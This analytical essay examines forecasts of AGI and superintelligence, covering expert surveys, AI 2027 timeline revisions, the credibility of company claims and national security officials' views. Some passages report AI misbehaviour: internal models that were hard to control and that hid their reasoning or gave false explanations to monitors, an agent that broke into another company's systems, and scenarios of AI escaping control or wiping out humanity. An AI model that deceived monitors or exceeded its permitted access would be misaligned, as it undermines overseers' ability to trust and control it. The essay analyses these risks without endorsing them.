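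The respondents' greatest military worry, which 62% put among their top three risks, was that AI would speed up operations until human commanders could not control them. Autonomous weapons that kill without human approval ranked second, and the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI ranked third. About 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to reduce that risk. When asked how AI would change war in general, the largest group, 32%, did not know, while 23% expected new conflict between great powers and 15% expected no significant change.

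Many thought the armed forces would struggle to use AI even if the technology was ready. They complained of incompatible data systems, too few staff who understand AI, and slow purchasing, which came up in about a quarter of the comments on obstacles. One wrote that the military with "the highest learning rate" would outperform others even if its AI was slightly worse. If so, a country could reach superintelligence first and still lose its advantage to a rival that reorganised its forces faster.

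Nearly all respondents (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems autonomously. Fewer (56%) would prohibit autonomous lethal weapons from killing without human authorisation, although respondents ranked these weapons second among the risks. In information warfare, 60% named influence campaigns that AI creates and adapts by itself as a leading threat, and 55% named fake intelligence that could sway leaders in a crisis. On arms control, 61% wanted the United States to seek agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed this.

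### Does China describe the same race?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Western analysts describe a different emphasis in Chinese official texts. Negele and colleagues find that the Chinese government's rhetoric is less about winning a race and more about economic benefits. They report that the government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an AI industry worth $100 billion that generates more than $1 trillion in other industries.

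The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission takes a more suspicious view of China's aims, but the language it quotes is also mostly economic. Xi Jinping has called for "new quality productive forces", meaning growth from advanced industries, and for ending dependence on "chokepoint" technologies that Western countries control. The commission thinks he also wants to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan and to overtake the United States. Those are the aims of a strategic rival, but Xi could hold them without believing that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything.

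Public documents might not reveal such a belief even if Chinese leaders held it. According to Negele and colleagues, a record of an April 2023 Politburo meeting chaired by Xi shows that they were already discussing AGI. AI Frontiers argues that American planners should assume Chinese analysts understand the strategic stakes as well as they do. Trump has not always treated the contest as one that only one side can win. In May 2026, he said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including its nuclear, biological and cyber risks (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*).

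## When experts expect it and why they disagree

Plans that depend on superintelligence also depend on when it arrives. Published forecasts range from 2027 to 2116, but those two dates are for different events, and neither means much unless the reader knows what question the forecasters were answering.

### What the surveys asked and found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and together gave it a 50% chance only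 by 2116.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for full automation partly to economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption. Since machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, the gap must come from how people approached the two questions. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated, which probably made them think of the jobs that are hardest to automate. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions and showing how widely individual researchers differ.

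These forecasts predate the advances of the past three years, and they were already changing quickly. Forecasts made a year earlier put the same two dates at 2060 and 2164.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about a demanding form of AGI. To qualify, a system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

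Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. (Grace's 2047 is for a different milestone, so the match is a coincidence.) Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median respondent in each group thought only 80% likely. Once that doubt is included, the typical expert gives AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may not come from the same person.

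The panel expects AI to matter long before then. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its effect on society will at least match that of agriculture. That is well above the chance they gave AGI by 2039, so some of them must think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI. Their views also changed little. Among panelists who rated AI's likely impact on a ten-point scale in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

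The panel answered before the advances of the summer and autumn, and at least one of its forecasts soon looked too low. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

The stricter AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, requires one system to pass a two-hour conversation test and expert exams, solve programming problems, and direct a robot that assembles a model car. None of the tests involves doing a job, so a system could pass them all without being able to replace an office worker. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for the site's AGI questions had moved by early 2026 from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

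In its survey *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research organisation, asked more than 350 foreign policy experts in spring 2026 how AI would affect the world by 2035. CFR did not ask them when AGI would arrive, so the survey can't be cited for a date.

Reviews of the whole field reach cautious conclusions. Negele and colleagues, who stopped collecting evidence in November 2025, considered it plausible that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares five kinds of expert. All five groups had shortened their estimates, and the review finds none of the groups very reliable.

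### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is one of the few forecasters that publish their predicted dates often enough for outsiders to see them change. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027, OpenBrain's AI overtakes the company's human programmers. It then takes over the company's research and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down enough to keep control, and a small group of company heads and officials ends up with most of the power.

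The group never predicted 2027 with confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the team, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, but that his median had already slipped to 2028 and other members expected later dates. It suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

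The group now forecasts three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

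The table gives median dates from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. Dates are comparable only within a column.

| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
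| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In 2025 the forecast dates moved later, partly because events were progressing more slowly than in the scenario and partly because Lifland corrected and then replaced the forecasting model. Several newspapers reported that the group had abandoned 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the newspapers had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with his new median. His AGI median had moved later by two or three years, a smaller change than that comparison implied.

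The dates moved earlier again in spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that time horizons were doubling faster than the group had thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder to an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year, instead of three.

By August the group preferred to work from how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version of this method. Let *u* be the current speed-up, where 2 means that programmers work twice as fast as they would without AI, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. The speed-up reaches a target *U* after

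*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, with a target of 20. By this calculation, the target would be reached in 21 months, in May 2028. His own forecast was six months earlier because it also drew on other methods.

The result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up work now. METR had measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at about 4. With the same formula, a current speed-up of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027. Two people who agree on how the trend will continue could therefore differ by 20 months because they disagree about how much AI helps today.

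The sharpest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that assessment to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reran their model and kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

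All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They give AGI, by their demanding definition, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

That is a large change in a few days, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. They could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong. Several of their methods also rely on data from Anthropic, including its employees' own estimates of their productivity, so the methods could agree and all be wrong. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the researchers giving these warnings belong to a small circle, and that even within it most people expect the extreme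 dangers in a few years, not a few months. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed herself, says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### Wording and hidden conditions

Survey organisers can ask for the year by which a milestone is 50% likely, or for its probability by a given year. People often give inconsistent answers to the two questions. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move the forecast date for the same definition of a milestone by 10 to 15 years.

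The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of other people's opinions. The institute had already corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, after readers found an error in how it presented answers to a similar question. Someone who expects 20% of a panel to choose "rapid progress" in 2030 doesn't necessarily see a 20% chance of rapid progress. They might be certain that progress will be moderate and that a fifth of their colleagues will misjudge it.

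Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies pause development next year, the milestones it forecast for 2027 will not happen that year, but this would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The institute still found wide disagreement about how fast AI would change society. Much of that disagreement concerns three questions of fact.

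### Are current methods enough?

If companies can reach AGI by improving today's language models, they mainly need more computing power, data and engineering, and the next few years matter most. If AGI requires a new idea, as Yann LeCun believes, nobody can predict when that idea will come.

CFR's experts also split on how many countries or companies would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 46% expected only a few and 54% expected dozens, with only 10% answering near the middle of the scale. Their summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggests that the first group expects bigger and costlier models to stay ahead, while the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap.

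They may be right, but the survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons, and only 17% of those who gave their field worked in AI or computer science. Respondents aged 35 to 49 were also more likely to expect concentration (61%) than those 65 and older (32%). The second view doesn't imply that AGI will come late, because a breakthrough that made advanced AI cheap could also bring AGI sooner.

Even people with short timelines see possible obstacles. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland considers a shortage of training data possible. Brendan Halstead thinks the obstacle to an Automated Coder could be a lack of honesty and sound judgment rather than a lack of technical skill. A company would still need its engineers if its AI wrote excellent programs but sometimes gave false reports about whether they worked.

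### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slow in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades and with people and institutions in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slower process of adoption, in which people learn to use the products and organisations rearrange their work. Different things limit the speed of each step. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital has to find out whether it harms patients. The paper's example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its maker's tests, but when researchers checked it in hospitals,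 it missed two thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms.

Better models don't automatically remove this delay, because a system can learn much of what it needs to know only by being used. Self-driving cars improved by driving, and companies could let them drive more only as they became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor think many valuable jobs are like this. The knowledge these jobs require is in people's heads and in how particular organisations work, and an AI system can't acquire it faster than those organisations let it learn by trial and error.

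They also doubt that superintelligence would bring the power that others expect. They argue that the world's unpredictability limits how well anyone can do some tasks, and that people are already close to that limit. They forecast that AI will not substantially outperform trained people, especially teams, at predicting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking the results.

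AI research may not depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI, because a company can use its own models the day it trains them, without waiting for regulators, hospitals or cautious customers. The AI Futures Project expects capabilities to advance rapidly this way while ordinary offices hardly change. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the resulting systems would still face the same delays in adoption outside the laboratory. Their argument is persuasive for medicine but much weaker for cyberattacks, since an attacker doesn't need the victim's permission.

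In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay with several of the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor still didn't expect strong AGI soon. Their argument about diffusion has held up fairly well through the advances of 2026, since neither productivity nor unemployment has changed dramatically. Their doubts about the arrival of strong AGI predate METR's assessment and have not yet been tested against comparable evidence from inside a company.

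### How fast would takeoff go?

Forecasters who agree about when AI will automate programming can still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, because they expect different things to happen in between. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen if AI sped up its own development. They ran it because better tests of AI's research skills had not settled what high scores would mean for the economy.

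Halstead's August forecast shows how much these forecasts rely on guesswork. He assumed a one-in-four chance that steps missing from his model would make the transition from Automated Coder to AGI take at least six months. He also drew the maximum length of the transition at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. No company has yet made this transition, so he had no past cases to calibrate either assumption.

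### What would change their minds

Kokotajlo's forecast is the easiest to test. In August he gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by April 2030, if nobody slowed development. If the leading company still needed its human engineers in May 2030, he would have been badly wrong. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070, so the same outcome would barely count against his forecast. If another inspection of Anthropic in late 2027 still found a twofold speed-up, that would already undermine the November forecasts.

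Another proof or a higher programming score should do little to change the minds of those who think current methods are inadequate. They should reconsider if a language model could join a company, learn an unfamiliar job over several months and then exercise good judgment in it. Experts who expect AGI around mid-century give a median forecast of 2030 for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. If models did so in early 2027, those experts would have reason to move their other forecasts earlier.

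The benchmark results that AI companies usually publish are less likely to change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, because in the joint essay they and the *AI 2027* team already expected AI to beat most existing benchmarks soon. Stronger evidence against their view would be hospitals, banks and power companies giving AI unsupervised control of important decisions within a year or two of its becoming capable, and not having to take that control back after a run of failures. An AI that reliably beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections would also contradict one of their plainest predictions.

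## How far forecasts and company claims can be trusted

Critics of superintelligence forecasts complain that earlier forecasts of the same kind failed, and that many of today's forecasters run companies that profit if people believe them. These complaints need separate answers, because forecasters may be right, or wrong by decades, whether or not they stand to gain.

### Errors in both directions

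In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He had no AI company to promote, but his forecast was still wrong, since in 1985 no machine could drive a taxi or summarise a newspaper article.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. Fifteen had already failed, and predictions commonly differed by fifty years. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The cynical explanation is that forecasters choose a date that makes their work look important but falls too late to embarrass them during their careers. The data did not support another cynical theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions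 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

People still cite Armstrong and Sotala (2012) for its finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently misread a column describing how people reached their predictions as a list of who was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who choose to work on AGI, some of whom now run the leading AI companies, expect it unusually soon.

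Armstrong and Sotala's other reasons for doubt still hold. Experts become good at prediction when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback about AGI. Forecasters are also far better at estimating how long steady engineering will take than when a new idea will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an idea that can't be dated was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They inferred from the problem's age that a proof was probably not imminent, and Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years after the paper.

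More recent forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

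| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One such miss would prove little, because unlikely things happen. The four misses are fairer to count as one large error, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all of them. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide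 from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and the median expert 60 times as much.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. This is mildly encouraging for people who extrapolate METR's time horizons, though the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so it is not a guide to whose long-term views to trust. A forecast about AGI will be a more relevant test in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists.

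Simon forecast that machines would replace all human work, while the tournament's AI questions were mostly about test scores. Forecasters could easily be too late in predicting when AI will pass a test and too early in predicting when passing it will let AI replace people.

### Executives' forecasts that have come due

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

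Six months after Dario Amodei's prediction, AI was writing nowhere near 90% of the software industry's code, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* uses a more generous test, looking only at Anthropic. It estimates that after seven months, AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that this was not uniform across teams.

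Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's code between nine and 15 months after Amodei's forecast, or three to nine months late. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code, but called Amodei's remarks too facile. Redwood guesses that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Anyone who took Amodei to mean that companies would not need programmers by March 2026 was wrong by much more than nine months, but he had said at the same event that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

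Mark Zuckerberg's forecast is harder to check. In April 2025 he said that AI would probably do "maybe half the development" on one Meta project within a year, Michigan Public reported in *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). He did not specify whether he meant lines of code, hours of work or finished features, and he hedged with both "probably" and "maybe", so almost no result would contradict the forecast.

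In October 2025 OpenAI's Altman set a goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and the company announced on 6 September that it had succeeded, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But OpenAI both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it. The term "intern" is also vague, since some interns run experiments and others mostly need supervision.

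Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That is good accuracy for a forecast made ten years ahead, but the same error would matter much more for his January 2026 forecast that powerful AI could be one or two years away, because a two-year delay would double or triple the wait.

Anthropic has said it expects powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood worries that the company will be slow to admit it was wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by then. By contrast, the AI Futures Project has published every change to its forecast dates since *AI 2027* came out, even when the change was embarrassing.

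### Are the claims marketing?

A group of scientists made this accusation in a 2025 letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the financial motive is easy to document. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its registration statement, which a company must file with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The company would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of the proposed price range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It had $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months and $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion at mid-year. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep supplying money,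 and both are more likely if people believe that AI will soon surpass humans.

Warnings can also sell a product, because a model described as dangerous also sounds powerful. Critics call this "doom marketing". Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown in AI development only days after it filed confidentially to go public. In an earlier case, OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, then released it nine months later without disaster. An engineer quoted by The Decoder thought the delay had achieved little, because others could easily replicate the work.

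The argument that company claims are marketing seems stronger against forecasts of rapid progress than against warnings of catastrophe. Anthropic's prospectus would be an obvious place to use danger as a sales pitch, but Mowshowitz, who read the October version closely, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". However, the filing has over 90 pages of risk factors, where companies list every conceivable risk, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as AI that improves itself, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

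Companies also have reasons to make their models sound less capable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, so the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

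### What the securities filing adds

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

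A company's claim in a registration statement deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its business claims before it goes public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can also sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

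The legal standard is looser for opinions and expectations. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the company did not believe the opinion, or if it misled them by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. So the filing is good evidence that Anthropic expects its research to accelerate, but weaker evidence that it will. The statement also suits both regulators, who can read it as a sign that the company is applying its safety rules early, and investors, who can read it as a promise of faster progress.

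### What employees say

Employees who own shares also benefit from hype, so those who gave up money are more persuasive. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, two months before he would have received his shares, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that many executives express more fear in private than to the press. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher, Marks, as saying that more senior employees are more concerned. Senior staff usually know the most, but they also tend to own the most shares, so his observation alone doesn't show whether their concern comes from knowledge or financial interest.

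On 24 November Axios published a broader account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. They said some models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

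The employees' warning seems unlikely to have been marketing, because they accused their own executives of losing touch with the risks and said they feared that profit would come before safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In early trading that day, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, although they might have fallen without the warning.

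The report is harder to assess as evidence about the models. The sources are anonymous, Axios published no test results, and two dozen people cannot show how common a view is at companies with thousands of employees. Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Her sources give good reason to think the fear is real and current methods of control are inadequate, but they do not give a date for superintelligence.

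### Sincerity and self-interest

Simon and most of the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were presumably sincere. Employees who give up money show that they believe what they say, but they may all believe it for the same reasons. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and they then work alongside others who expect the same thing. The concerns of a hundred employees are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be.

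A motive, on the other hand, affects how much a statement tells the listener. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is about to automate its research. If the company would announce this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, an announcement should raise the listener's estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%.

If the company would make the announcement whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 30%. Self-interest can make a claim worthless as evidence, but it is no reason to lower the estimate. A statement that loses the company money can count for much more. If a company would delay a lucrative product 40% of the time when the claim was true and only 10% of the time when it was false, a delay would raise the estimate from 30% to about 63%.

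The same caution applies to sceptics. Yann LeCun's start-up will benefit if investors decide that language models are a dead end, though he may still be right about them. Sarma and colleagues treat the money that companies invest in AI as a useful signal, because investors lose it if they are wrong. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies they make forecasts about. METR came close to that independence at Anthropic, but Anthropic decided which of its evidence the public could see.

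## What policymakers believe about the forecasts

Officials may keep their belief in a forecast private, or act on a forecast they don't believe. A senator might privately expect AGI by 2032, avoid the subject in public because it sounds strange to voters, and vote against an AI safety bill because she thinks it wouldn't work. Confidential surveys come closest to measuring belief, since speeches and posts show what politicians want people to hear, and laws and orders show what a government has done but often not why.

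President Trump's conduct in September 2026 shows the risk of inferring a policymaker's beliefs from statements or actions. In mid-September he called the AI industry's warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes safety audits. Neither the posts nor the accord shows whether he expects AI to surpass people, or when.

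### Forecasts from national security officials

The best evidence of what policymakers privately believe is the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of American national security practitioners, which also asked about AI in war. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They promised confidentiality and offered $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work. Of the respondents, 87% had served or were still serving in the US government, for a median of ten years.

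Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for each milestone. The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) systems as significantly surpassing humans in all of them.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Best guess for AGI-like systems | Median 2032; 63% said 2032 or earlier, 80% said 2035 or earlier |
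| Best guess for the transition to superintelligence | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% said at least 10%; most gave a lower figure |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority said below 1% |
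| Highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that 81% expect superintelligence within ten years of AGI. That figure probably excludes the 20 people who said never, since those 20 alone make up 18% of the sample. If so, the share of all respondents who expect it that soon is closer to two thirds.

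The researchers consider the officials' dates close to those of professional forecasters, and cite the AI Futures Project's model and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. Both are at the early end of the range of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 or later, and their stricter definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The loss-of-control estimates look odd beside the catastrophe estimates. The typical respondent sees a one-in-three chance that AI escapes human control within ten years, but most put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 10%. These answers are consistent only if respondents think that most losses of control would kill fewer than 10 million people. Some may have been thinking of a single AI agent that breaks out of a test. On 21 July, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed an incident of roughly this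 kind, in which an agent had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anyone who had such an event in mind should now put the chance at 100%, while someone imagining a permanent takeover could reasonably stay at 15%. The wording of the question may therefore explain much of the spread in the answers.

The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, so the typical respondent thinks it is twice as likely not to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Mariami Tkeshelashvili said the opposite at the launch event, describing respondents as "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years".

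The survey's most quoted result, from its foreword, is that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and their limit. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The majority is therefore 34 people, or 31% of the full sample, and some of the nine may have put the risk slightly below their limit.

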